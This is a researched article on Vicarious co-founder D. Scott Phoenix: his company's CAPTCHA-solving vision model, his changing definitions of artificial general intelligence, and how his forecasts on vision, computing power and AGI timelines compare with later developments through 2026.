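# D. Scott Phoenix on what artificial general intelligence would be and how soon it would come

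## Who is D. Scott Phoenix, and what did Vicarious set out to build?

D. Scott Phoenix is an American entrepreneur and investor. In 2010 he and the neuroscientist Dileep George founded Vicarious, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of tasks a person can. Phoenix was its chief executive until 2022, when Intrinsic, the robotics company of Google's parent Alphabet, bought it. During those years he told many reporters what he thought AGI would be like and roughly when it would come, and some of his dates are now close enough to check.

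Phoenix came to AI from the start-up world. He studied computer science and entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, co-founded a touchscreen analytics firm, Frogmetrics, and took it through the start-up incubator Y Combinator in 2008. He then became entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, according to Intrinsic's *D. Scott Phoenix*, a staff biography. George supplied the science, having written a Stanford doctorate on hierarchical models of the brain and co-founded an earlier brain-inspired AI company, Numenta, with Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky. The earliest interviews give the name of George's co-founder as "Scott Brown", as in Bloomberg TV's *Scott Brown & Dileep George, Co-Founders, Vicarious Systems* (2011). Brown and Phoenix are almost certainly the same man, since a press release on the website of Good Ventures (2012), an early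 investor, lists Phoenix and George as the only founders.

After the sale, Phoenix spent a year at Intrinsic and then became a partner at Fifty Years, a venture capital firm. In announcing the hire, the firm said he had started Vicarious because he thought AGI offered the best ratio of reward to effort for improving human life. It added that nobody was funding AI companies in 2010. That is a slight exaggeration, because DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, started that year and shared Founders Fund as an investor with Vicarious. Phoenix told Rusli (2014), for the Wall Street Journal article *Attempting to Code the Human Brain*, that the two start-ups had briefly discussed forming a single company.

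By January 2015 Vicarious had raised $70 million from backers such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk (Mangalindan, 2015, *In development*, Fortune). It eventually raised more than $250 million, and its investors also included Thiel, Jeff Bezos, Marc Benioff and Vinod Khosla.

These people were paying for research. Phoenix told the reporter for ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine* that anything the company shipped would be a side effect of its work on general AI. The founders had registered Vicarious as a flexible purpose corporation, a Californian type of for-profit company that may put a social aim ahead of profit, and they told Rusli that they would never make or sell software for military attack drones.

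### Siri, Watson and the ants

Nearly all AI at the time was narrow, meaning that it was built for one task or a few and could not easily learn others. Phoenix explained the difference to ZDNet by comparing Apple's phone assistant Siri with IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! Both answer questions asked in ordinary English, but Phoenix argued that if Apple's engineers wanted Siri to play Jeopardy!, they "would basically have to start over", because the two systems' code is entirely different. A general system would take on the new task without a rewrite. He added that it should do so with the same training data that people get. A program that needed a million examples to learn what a child learns from five would not meet that standard, however well it eventually performed. Vicarious later judged its own work by the same standard.

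In the World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (2015), Phoenix made the same point with animals. Ants do complicated things, but they rely on simple assumptions that make them easy to fool. One species of beetle lives in ant nests and eats the workers and larvae, and the ants tolerate it because it imitates the sounds of their queen. Phoenix thought that self-driving cars lost in parking garages had much the same problem. He compared the step his company wanted to take to the one from reptile to mammalian brains. Mammals have a neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which is used in perception, language, movement and reasoning.

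George and his Vicarious colleagues Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli later turned the comparison into an argument in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020). They wrote that evolution reached general intelligence through a new architecture that builds models of the world, not by accumulating specialised circuits. They likened each deep-learning system to an organism in its own niche. The argument's weakness is its assumption that such systems must stay in their niches as they grow. The large language models of the following years fit that assumption badly.

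### Principles without neurons

Vicarious set out to find the principles that make a brain work and write them as algorithms, rather than simulate a brain neuron by neuron. Phoenix explained this with an analogy to aviation, saying the company wanted "the lift, thrust, and friction of intelligence".

George explained the reasons at more length in the *Dileep George* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He criticized the Blue Brain Project, whose researchers built detailed models of single neurons, wired them together according to connection statistics measured in experiments, and watched what happened. When such a simulation misbehaves, its builders have no theory to debug it with, so they can only add detail. George compared them to someone who has an excellent model of one transistor and hopes to get a microprocessor by connecting many transistors, without knowing Boolean logic.

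George and colleagues described a three-way test for finding the principles, which they called triangulation. Researchers take a finding about the brain and ask whether it matches some regularity in the physical world, and whether a program that incorporates it would learn faster. They keep the finding only if both answers are yes, and then they have to build it into software that does a real job. For example, the visual cortex processes outlines and surfaces in separate, interleaved columns of cells. This matches the physical world, where objects mostly consist of smooth patches with sharp borders. And a program that stores shape apart from surface has to learn the shape of a banana only once, which would explain why people recognise a rainbow-coloured banana the first time they see one.

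This rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning algorithm can be efficient at every problem. An algorithm learns quickly by making assumptions, but each assumption also rules out some problems. George and colleagues were looking for assumptions strong enough to make learning quick but general enough to cover whatever people are good at. They argued that the human brain is proof that such a set exists.

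Phoenix also relied on the premise that the neocortex consists of a single simple circuit, repeated many times. If that is right, whoever works out the circuit for vision has most of what is needed for language and movement too, so a company that wanted to build a mind could reasonably begin with vision. George and colleagues put it more carefully, saying that the neocortex is largely uniform but that regions do specialise. The founders had said on Bloomberg TV in 2011 that they would start with vision. The system would then act on its surroundings and learn cause and effect, and higher reasoning would build on that. Phoenix liked to illustrate the link between seeing and reasoning by asking whether a nail that John has hammered into a wall is horizontal or vertical. Most people answer by picturing John, even though it sounds like a logic question.

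Phoenix summed up the business case as "arbitrage", which in finance means profiting from a price gap between two markets. He saw a similar gap between what neuroscientists had learned in thirty years and what machine-learning engineers were using. Most other groups worked with neural networks, which are programs of many simple connected units whose connection strengths a computer adjusts to fit data. Phoenix regarded these as very coarse approximations of the brain that dated from the 1970s and 1980s.

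This argument had some merit. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) cites brain studies dating from 1988 to 2015, so the knowledge was newer. Some of it was also missing from standard practice. George pointed out that feedback connections far outnumber forward ones in the visual cortex, whereas the usual image-recognition network passed signals one way, from pixels to label. But a recent discovery about the brain may be of no use to an engineer, and only a working program could show whether the arbitrage would succeed.

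### How the program reads a bent letter

The program was the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), a vision model whose structure draws on findings about the visual cortex. Vicarious tested it on CAPTCHAs, the images of distorted letters that websites use to keep automated programs out. Phoenix called them a kind of visual Turing test. People can read a new style of CAPTCHA without practice, and he wanted to reproduce that ability.

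RCN's training starts with clean letters. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of AI research inspired by child development, contrasts this with earlier CAPTCHA breakers, which were trained on large sets of distorted examples. RCN breaks each letter's outline into a hierarchy, with short edges at the bottom, corners and curves above them, and whole letters at the top. A separate part of the model handles surfaces, so it makes no difference whether an A is black or striped.

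RCN also lets a letter's outline bend, because each piece can shift a little from its usual place. If the pieces moved independently, the letter could fall apart. Sideways links between neighbouring pieces prevent this by making each piece follow when the one next to it moves, so the outline stays continuous while the whole letter leans or stretches.

To read a picture, RCN first works upward from the edges it detects to a list of candidate letters. When the letters are crowded together, this list will contain mistakes. George and colleagues give the example of a "u" and an "n" so close together that part of the pair looks like an "m". RCN therefore also works downward from each candidate letter to the edges it implies, and compares combinations of letters by how well they account for everything in the picture. It may reject the "m" even if it fits its own patch very well, because "un" leaves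 less of the picture unexplained. RCN alternates between the two passes until it settles on one reading.

If *x* is the picture and *z* is a full description of it (which letters it contains, where they are, and how they are bent), RCN looks for the *z* that makes *p*(*x* | *z*) × *p*(*z*) as large as possible. The first factor measures how well the description predicts the picture, and the second measures how plausible the description was before the picture was considered. RCN finds only an approximate answer, and George and colleagues acknowledge that no efficient method can guarantee even an approximately correct one for a model with this many loops. They found that the calculation worked better when they copied the timing of the brain, which settles outlines before surfaces.

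The same RCN that recognises a letter can also draw new versions of it or fill in an edge that another object hides, without retraining for each task. Vicarious presented this as a modest form of generality. The results were rougher for images other than letters. When Rusli wrote about the company in 2014, from one example of a cow, its software had drawn others in various poses, all grey and pixelated, one with a very long neck. "We don't have the perception problem solved," Phoenix told her.

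### The CAPTCHA claim and the evidence for it

Vicarious announced in October 2013 that its software could solve CAPTCHAs 90% of the time. It released a video of the program working on images from major websites, but no paper. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, had received as many as fifty such claims in ten years, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, and he found it hard to tell how much better this one was than other work in the field. Yann LeCun, the neural-network researcher who soon afterwards took charge of Facebook's AI laboratory, called the announcement a "textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind" and asked for papers or tests on standard data sets. His objection was that nobody outside the company could check the claim, and neither Vicarious reply addressed it. Phoenix said the company did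 not want to give spammers ideas, and George said that writing papers ties researchers to a one-year horizon.

George, Phoenix and ten colleagues published the evidence four years later in a *Science* paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. A single RCN model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA useless once a program can solve 1% of them, so RCN had broken all four. According to the company, it reached up to 90% only after tuning a model to one style, so the 2013 figure probably came from a tuned model. People did much better than the general model, scoring about 87% on the reCAPTCHA images.

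Vicarious wanted its systems to learn from as little data as a person does, so the amount of training data RCN needed mattered more than its scores. Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* reported that RCN reached its reCAPTCHA result from five examples of each character. A convolutional network, the standard type of neural network for images, needed a training set 50,000 times larger and was less robust to small changes in the picture, according to a passage of the Science paper that Simanaitis (2017) quotes. RCN also beat deep neural networks at reading text in photographs of real scenes, with 300 times less data.

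The larger ratio, 50,000-fold, came from one particular neural network, and better engineering closed most of that gap within about a year. *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes a convolutional network trained on 500 images, the training portion of Vicarious's own reCAPTCHA set. It was 10% more accurate than RCN at half the image resolution. A deeper version, also trained on artificially altered copies of the images, did 20% better than RCN and exceeded the human score. RCN still had some advantage in data efficiency, since it needed only a few clean examples of each character rather than 500 labelled CAPTCHAs.

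Meanwhile, Vicarious had moved on to the second stage of its plan, cause and effect, with a program called Schema Networks. Its researchers reported in 2017 that the program learned faster than A3C, a well-known DeepMind algorithm, and generalized better to situations outside its training. Fifty Years, an investor, later simplified this to say that Vicarious "beat DeepMind at Atari", and credited Phoenix and George with the first AI that could solve any CAPTCHA. But RCN failed on a third or more of the CAPTCHAs in every style that the Science paper covered, and its developers described their work that year as one small step on a long path.

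## What did Phoenix say AGI would be?

Phoenix defined AGI differently from one interview to the next, giving three main definitions between 2014 and 2018. A machine could meet one of them while failing another.

### A computer that thinks like a person

Phoenix's shortest definition dates from March 2014, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Vicarious had raised $40 million from a group including Zuckerberg, Musk and the actor Ashton Kutcher. Lifeboat Foundation's *Zuckerberg, Musk Invest in Artificial-Intelligence Company* reproduces the passage. In that account, if you translate the neocortex into computer code, "you have a computer that thinks like a person". Phoenix added, "Except it doesn't have to eat or sleep." Only the quoted words are his. The rest is the reporter's, including the description of the company's goal as replicating the neocortex. The Washington Times (2014) repeated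 the quotation, along with Phoenix's hopes that the technology would cure diseases, make renewable energy affordable and do jobs that people do now.

This definition doesn't limit how much data the computer may learn from. It also doesn't specify whether thinking "like a person" means only reaching the answers a person would or also reaching them in the same way. Phoenix seems to have meant both, at least in 2015, when he told the World Economic Forum that Vicarious's systems would learn to solve problems "the way a person would", by building a model of reality from past experience and what they were sensing.

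A computer that thought at human speed and never slept or stopped would do the work of only about four people, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them. Phoenix later claimed far more than that.

### From birth to adulthood

In April 2016 Phoenix gave Forbes a much stricter definition in *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel* (High, 2016). He complained that people stop calling something AI as soon as a computer can do it, and that companies could attach the label to almost anything, such as a spam filter. He said Vicarious meant something specific by AI and wanted to write a program that would start with "the same sensory experiences that a human being has from birth to adulthood", learn the same concepts and have the same abilities.

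Someone could in principle run this as a test, because it specifies both the program's input and the result it must produce. The input would be about 105,000 hours of sights, sounds and touch, which is eighteen years at sixteen waking hours a day. The program would have to learn from that input everything an ordinary adult understands and can do.

The test is hard because it limits experience. According to *Baby Scale* (2026), language models need many orders of magnitude more words than children hear before they start to do anything useful. The study trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between six months and three years of age. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at understanding meaning and facts about the world than models trained on synthetic text did.

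*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) suggests one reason a child's experience is difficult material for a program that learns from pictures and words. A caption on the web usually describes its picture, but the talk around a child only loosely matches what the child is looking at. For example, a father may say that Grandma is coming while the baby stares at a shoe.

Phoenix's wording restricts the program's experience but not what its programmers build in beforehand. That seems fair, since a newborn's brain is not blank either, and it suited a company that was looking for good built-in assumptions. The wording also doesn't address the fact that children partly choose their own experience. A toddler who wonders what is in a cup can tip it over. A program that only watched a recording of that toddler's life would receive the same sights and sounds but couldn't try anything, so a fair version of the test would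 probably have to give it a body.

### Causes, new ideas and imagined futures

Two years later, on PBS's *The Futurists* (2018), Phoenix described existing AI as a tool that matches whatever it sees to a large set of data. He said AGI would instead reason about cause and effect, come up with new ideas, imagine possible futures and act on what it had imagined.

Understanding cause and effect takes more than matching patterns. A program trained on enough weather records will learn that a barometer's needle falls before a storm. To predict that pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain, it also needs a model of what causes what. Imagining futures depends on such a model, because a machine that compares several actions before choosing one must predict what each would change.

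The list is a loose definition, though, because it does not specify how widely the machine must have these faculties or how much data it may use to acquire them. Chess programs compare thousands of possible futures before each move, and the best have produced ideas that surprised grandmasters. Vicarious's own Schema Networks dealt with cause and effect in video games. Phoenix cannot have meant to count either as AGI, and he addressed breadth later in the programme, saying that AGI should in theory be able to solve any problem humans can solve.

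A program could meet some of Phoenix's descriptions of AGI and fail others. If a program learned from millions of books and films and could then do any job that an adult can, it would have the faculties Phoenix listed on PBS and, as far as anybody could tell from its work, would think like a person. It would still fail the birth-to-adulthood test, because it needed thousands of lifetimes' worth of material. Another program might run a chemical plant, understand what causes what in it, invent a better process and simulate the consequences before opening a valve. It would satisfy the PBS list within the plant, but it would not think like a person, because it could not follow a joke or look after a child.

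A program that passed the birth-to-adulthood test would also meet, or nearly meet, the other two definitions, since adults can plan and reason about causes. The 2016 definition is therefore the most demanding, and also the easiest to check. The looser wording of 2018 does not necessarily mean that Phoenix had lowered his aims. He was talking to a general television audience, and one of the presenters had just asked him what AI was. But any judgement about whether AGI has arrived depends heavily on which definition is used.

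### The last invention

Phoenix's reason for wanting such a machine stayed the same throughout. "If you invent artificial intelligence, that's the last invention you'll ever have to invent," he told Rusli in February 2014. According to Freethink's *Five insights*, the idea came to him in the shower when he was about 20, while he was ranking things he might do with his life. He was still discussing it on the podcast *Vicarious founder Scott Phoenix*, which The Sunday Times subtitled "Humanity's last invention".

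The British mathematician I. J. Good had already written in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, in a passage Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. Good meant a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It would therefore design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Phoenix claimed the same result for a machine that only equals people, so he needed a different argument.

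Phoenix made the argument using the example of cancer research. Someone who wants to cure cancer has to read the existing research, form a mental model of the disease, test treatments on cancer cells and use the results to correct the model. The argument depends on two assumptions, that invention in general works like this and that a human-level AI could do every part of it. The second follows from Phoenix's definitions, at least if the machine can handle physical objects.

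A machine that can invent things would end the need for people to invent only if it did so much faster or more cheaply than they could. If it were as good as one scientist and cost as much to run, it would just add one scientist to the world. Phoenix therefore imagined a machine researcher that had read every article about cancer and the human body, and that ran experiments day and night with 800,000 robot arms in a giant warehouse. Even if it were "no smarter than a human", he told Freethink, it would think "30,000 years worth of thoughts" every second and control a million arms instead of two.

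A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so 30,000 years have about 9.5 × 10¹¹. If the machine did that much thinking in one second, it would think nearly a trillion times as fast as a person, whereas the sleepless computer of 2014 did the work of four people.

Phoenix did not explain where the number came from. Hardware speed does not account for it. A processor's clock ticks a few billion times a second and a neuron fires at most several hundred times, a ratio of about ten million, which would make each second worth around four months of thought. He may have been picturing many minds working in parallel, in which case the machine would amount to more than a hundred times the world's population. Or he may just have wanted a very big number, since the number of robot arms he described also grew from 800,000 to a million within the same answer.

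Either way, "no smarter than a human" hardly fits. The phrase can be defended if it refers to the quality of each thought, since extra time does not always help, and a person who is missing the right idea could think for 30,000 years without making progress. But people mostly judge intelligence by what someone can work out in the time available, and this machine could spend six times the length of recorded history on a question before anyone had finished asking the next one. In any field where thinking is enough, it would be a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

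Cancer research also needs experiments, which take time however fast the machine thinks. Human cancer cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, and in one day the machine would think for 2.6 billion years. A trial on patients can last for years. The million arms could run independent experiments at the same time, such as tests of a million compounds, but if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, ten week-long rounds would still take ten weeks. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for the physical world, even infinitely fast thinking cannot make the project more than ten times faster.

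This counts against the boldest version of the claim, Phoenix's statement in Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence* that human-level AI could help people solve cancer, fusion power and cheap space travel "in hours or days". A machine with that much time to think would waste fewer experiments, and it might find cures that researchers had overlooked in existing results. It could also replace some experiments with simulations. But biologists run experiments largely because nobody knows enough about cells to simulate them reliably, and in Phoenix's own account the researcher learns from the laboratory. "Hours or days" is plausible for a problem in pure mathematics, but for a cancer drug it could at best be the time needed to pick a promising candidate.

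Phoenix left out a condition that Good had attached, which was that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If it were not, people would still have to invent a way of controlling it. Phoenix accepted that developers should test a new technology to make sure it behaves as expected, but he told ZDNet that AI research was at too early a stage for safety to need much more attention. When the World Economic Forum asked him about AI that improves itself and advances beyond human understanding, he replied that "no great thing is ever created suddenly". That is hard to reconcile with a machine that does 30,000 years of thinking per second, because much AI research consists of thinking and running programs, which makes it one of the fields that such a machine would speed up most.

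### Birds, aeroplanes and the human mind

In 2015 Phoenix told the World Economic Forum that Vicarious was building "a mathematical model of the human brain". In 2018 a PBS presenter asked whether he was trying to replicate the human mind. He said no, and compared his work to that of the Wright brothers, who weren't trying to replicate birds. Birds do many things unrelated to flying, he argued, and an aeroplane designer can ignore them. Similarly, finding a cure for cancer or cleaning up radioactive waste takes intelligence but not anger or vengefulness.

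The two statements are mostly consistent. In the 2015 interview Phoenix also spoke, more narrowly, of replicating the function of the neocortex. Fear and anger depend heavily on older structures beneath it, such as the amygdala and the hypothalamus. A company could model the neocortex without those structures, although it would then have to supply the machine's goals some other way. The history of flight also supports him. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How We Lifted Flight from Bird Evolution* (2020), the study of birds played an essential part in human flight, but people fly in a starkly different way from birds.

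The comparison fits his 2016 definition less well. An aeroplane does one thing that birds do, but it cannot perch on a branch or catch a fly. Phoenix had told High that his program should learn the same concepts as a person and have the same abilities, which is more like asking for an aircraft that does everything a bird does. Such a program would have to understand anger well enough to deal with angry people, even if it never felt anger itself. A mind without feelings also might not learn the same things from a human childhood, since curiosity and attachment to parents guide much of what children pay attention to.

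Phoenix defined AGI by what it could learn and do, and none of his definitions requires it to be conscious. When ZDNet asked whether general intelligence and machine consciousness go together, he said he would "leave that particular question to the philosophers".

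## How near did he say AGI was, and how have his forecasts held up?

Phoenix seems never to have given a year for AGI, at least in print. He told Freethink that when he first thought of building it, he asked himself whether he was 100 or 500 years too early. He decided that he was not, because computers were getting faster, researchers could image brain tissue in fine detail, and the data, people and money were all available. He was judging that it was the right time to try, which is compatible with success in ten years or in fifty. He discussed the 500-year question again on The Sunday Times' podcast, and he talked for almost an hour and a half on This Week in Startups' *Vicarious' Scott Phoenix on AI & race to unlock human brain* (May 2016). The published notes to both episodes give no date for AGI.

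He and George did attach dates to related things, such as computer vision, their investors' patience and the speed of computers.

### Human-level vision by 2016

In 2011 Vicarious's founders expected that within five years software would recognise objects as well as people do. They also said that their investors were looking fifteen or more years ahead. In 2015 Phoenix told the World Economic Forum that the company had a "10-plus-year time horizon", and contrasted this with venture capitalists who fund most start-ups for twelve months at a time. Both of these time horizons were about funding, but if they also reflect how long the founders thought AGI would take, they imply the mid-2020s or later. Phoenix came no closer than this to giving a date.

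The vision forecast came roughly true on time, but through neural networks built by others. In 2015 Microsoft researchers trained a network that missed 3.6% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, when given five guesses per picture. A person who had practised for the test missed about 5%. The comparison somewhat overstates the network's ability, since more than a hundred of the categories are breeds of dog, and networks of that period did much worse on objects seen from odd angles. Vicarious was further behind. In 2015 it was still working on adding colour, lighting, texture and motion to its vision system, and its main published result, two years later, was about reading letters.

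### Self-improving AI as "just stories"

In 2015 the World Economic Forum asked Phoenix about AI that learns to improve itself. He answered that people could write science fiction about AI rapidly becoming self-aware, "but for now those are just stories". This didn't quite address the question, since a program could design a better program without being self-aware. But he added that researchers still had to work out much more about how to build intelligent machines before such a thing became a real possibility, and he didn't expect the advances to "catch the industry by surprise". He compared studying AI's dangers to studying asteroids and deadly viruses, which he considered worthwhile work that didn't deserve special alarm. He told ZDNet that there had once been scare stories about steam engines coming to life.

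Few AI researchers would have disagreed with him then. A reporter for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) asked Vicarious how much time and money it spent guarding against superintelligence, and concluded from Phoenix's reply that the company was doing nothing. A neural-network pioneer in the same article thought that even a machine as intelligent as a mouse was a long way off. Musk had said that he invested in Vicarious to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money.

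In January 2015 Phoenix signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial. Two years after calling recursive self-improvement a story, he signed the institute's Asilomar principles (2017), one of which is that AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively must be subject to strict safety and control measures.

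"For now" was correct in 2015, and no AI system of the next several years improved itself in the sense the interviewer meant. That is less clear in 2026, because AI companies use their models to write software, including software for building the next models, although people still direct the work. The forecast that the industry would not be surprised has done badly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so.

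### What was supposed to happen by 2031

The year 2031 appears twice in accounts of Phoenix's plans, with different meanings. ZDNet's reporter wrote that by the time Vicarious launched its first full product, "it could be 2031". The article probably dates from 2015 or 2016, since it mentions the $10 million that Musk gave for AI safety research in January 2015 and a wait of 15 or 20 years. The estimate is the reporter's and concerns a product, so it is not Phoenix's date for AGI, though the product was presumably some form of general AI. Nobody will be able to check the estimate, because Vicarious was gone by 2022. According to George, its robotics business merged with Intrinsic and its research team joined DeepMind.

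The other 2031 forecast is Phoenix's own. He told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that within fifteen years the fastest computer would do more operations per second than there are neurons in the neocortex of everyone alive. The world then had about 7.4 billion people, and a human neocortex has about 16 billion neurons, so the threshold is

7.4 × 10⁹ × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 120 exaflops.

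Whether anyone has reached Phoenix's figure depends on how precise the operations must be. The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits. In November 2025 its leader was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 1.8 exaflops, or 1.5% of Phoenix's figure.

Neural networks, however, work well with 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three digits, and AI chips process those much faster. By early 2025 Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus cluster in Memphis. Each could do roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak, or 2 × 10²⁰ for the whole cluster. If peak speed at 16 bits counts, Phoenix's forecast came true about six years early. No real program keeps that many chips at their peak, but companies have built larger clusters since. At 64 bits, Colossus would have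 reached about a tenth of the target.

Phoenix had based his optimism on the claim that computers improve a thousandfold every ten years or so. This had been nearly true for supercomputers. The fastest machine passed a trillion operations per second in 1997 and a thousand trillion in 2008, eleven years later. The next factor of a thousand took fourteen years. Between 2015 and 2025 the top machine became only about fifty times faster, and if that rate continues, the leader in 2031 will still be six or seven times too slow to meet Phoenix's threshold at 64-bit precision. AI chips improved at closer to the rate he gave. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, counted a thousandfold gain in a single chip's AI speed over the ten years to 2023, but a factor of sixteen came from using less precise numbers.

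### Why counting neurons is not enough

The 2031 computer that Phoenix compared with all living brains would not be the equal of mankind, because he counted only one operation per second for each neuron. A neuron receives signals through thousands of connections and combines them many times a second.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a study of how much computing power would match a human brain. Its researcher consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods of estimation, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to do tasks as well as a brain does. On that estimate, Phoenix's threshold of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations would match about 120,000 people. In the forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the same calculation for everyone alive gives 8 × 10²⁴, more than 60,000 times Phoenix's threshold.

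Arithmetic speed may also be the wrong measure, because computers often spend more time moving data than calculating with it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead compares brains and machines by how fast they pass signals along the connections of a network. It found that the brain was as fast as the supercomputers of the time, or up to about ten times faster.

If these estimates are right, the hardware for one brain has existed for a long time. A supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, two years before Phoenix and George founded Vicarious, and a single Nvidia chip has been able to do roughly as much at 16-bit precision since 2022. This is consistent with what Phoenix told the World Economic Forum, that a great deal of computing power was going unused and that understanding the neocortex was the harder task. A forecast about the fastest computer is therefore little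 help in predicting when AGI will come, because a fast enough machine would still need the right program to think.

### The AI of 2026 against his definitions

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". He said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then announced that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out, but Phoenix's definitions offer a way to test their claims.

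His complaint that Siri could not play Jeopardy! without being rewritten no longer applies to the best AI. The same model can now answer quiz questions, write software and operate a computer without changes to its code.

Astra also does well when measured against Phoenix's description on PBS of a machine that reasons about causes, has new ideas, and imagines possible futures before acting. The closest thing to a direct test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive worlds without instructions. A player has to work out the goal and the rules by experiment, then plan how to reach the goal. When the non-profit ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. Six months later Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median person.

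The higher score seems the better guide to what Astra can do, because people playing these games also remember what they worked out a minute ago. But the standard set-up is fairer for comparing different companies' models. ARC Prize warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

As for new ideas, OpenAI put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in the same month and credited it to an internal model more capable than Astra. The problem, one of the best known in mathematics, asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. Astra turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society observed that feats by two different systems do not amount to one system that can do both. The objection matters because Phoenix wanted a single general machine, but it is weaker than it sounds because the stronger model was already running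 inside OpenAI.

The case is weakest on breadth, which Phoenix also asked for on PBS. In OpenAI's own results, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It would be strange for a human equivalent to do so much better at research mathematics than at office software. Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, noted many of the usual weaknesses alongside the strengths. The description "alien mind" also fits poorly with Phoenix's 2014 definition, a computer that thinks like a person.

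Others who followed the launch were also unconvinced. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) settled on "Proto-AGI" because the public evidence did not yet show human-level ability across all of real life, open-ended invention, or superiority at most paid work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement soon weakened the doubt about invention, at least in mathematics. The psychologist Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks, drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, of which a system should manage at least eight. One is to translate ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that can be verified, which is close to what Astra did. Others, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, are harder to judge. None of this covers physical work. In 2015 Phoenix told Mangalindan that he wanted AI to clean up the Fukushima reactor, treat Ebola patients and build infrastructure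 on Mars, and high scores on computer-based tests are poor evidence that a system could do any of these.

No leading model comes near passing the birth-to-adulthood test. Children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as much. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on 100 million words or fewer. Entrants have made real progress on grammar. But in 2024 the organisers reported that nobody had beaten their baseline models in the part of the contest that is closer to a childhood, where models learn from pictures as well as text.

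The test is what a program can learn from a human childhood, and no one has built a program that learns an adult's abilities from one. Phoenix spoke of all the senses, so one could object to measuring a childhood in words. The eye sends the brain about a megabyte per second, which comes to nearly 4 × 10¹⁴ bytes over the 105,000 waking hours of a childhood, several times the size of Llama 3's training text. By that measure, people need a great deal of data to learn. But most of what the eye sends is repetition, and children who are born blind still grow up to talk, reason and plan.

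### The bet against neural networks

Phoenix thought in 2015 that neural networks left "a lot of room for improvement". He was right, but he expected the improvement to come from neuroscience. Most of it came from more data, more computing power and engineering changes that owed little to the brain, above all the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Phoenix told IDG News Service, in *The 'summer of AI' is here, this startup chief says*, that he wanted "a single, unified algorithmic architecture" to reach human level in vision, language and movement. Transformers now handle all three, though not equally well.

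In the same interview, from mid-2016, he even described the conditions that made this possible. He said that AI's long winter was over, data had become abundant, the price of storage and computing was falling towards zero, and companies had learned that a tiny improvement in advertising could earn them a fortune. He expected rapid improvement to follow, and it did. This was probably his best forecast. The same conditions were bad for Vicarious, because its method was meant to need far less training than its rivals', which is not much of an advantage when data and computing are nearly free.

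Some of his more specific expectations failed too. Vicarious stressed embodiment, the idea that a system learns by having a body and acting on the world. Phoenix told IDG that "there's a lot of things you learn" that way. That may yet prove true for robots, but language models learned mathematics and programming without bodies. George and Phoenix could reply that neural networks came from brain science and that those used for image recognition copied an arrangement found in the visual cortex, though Phoenix thought the field had outgrown that older neuroscience.

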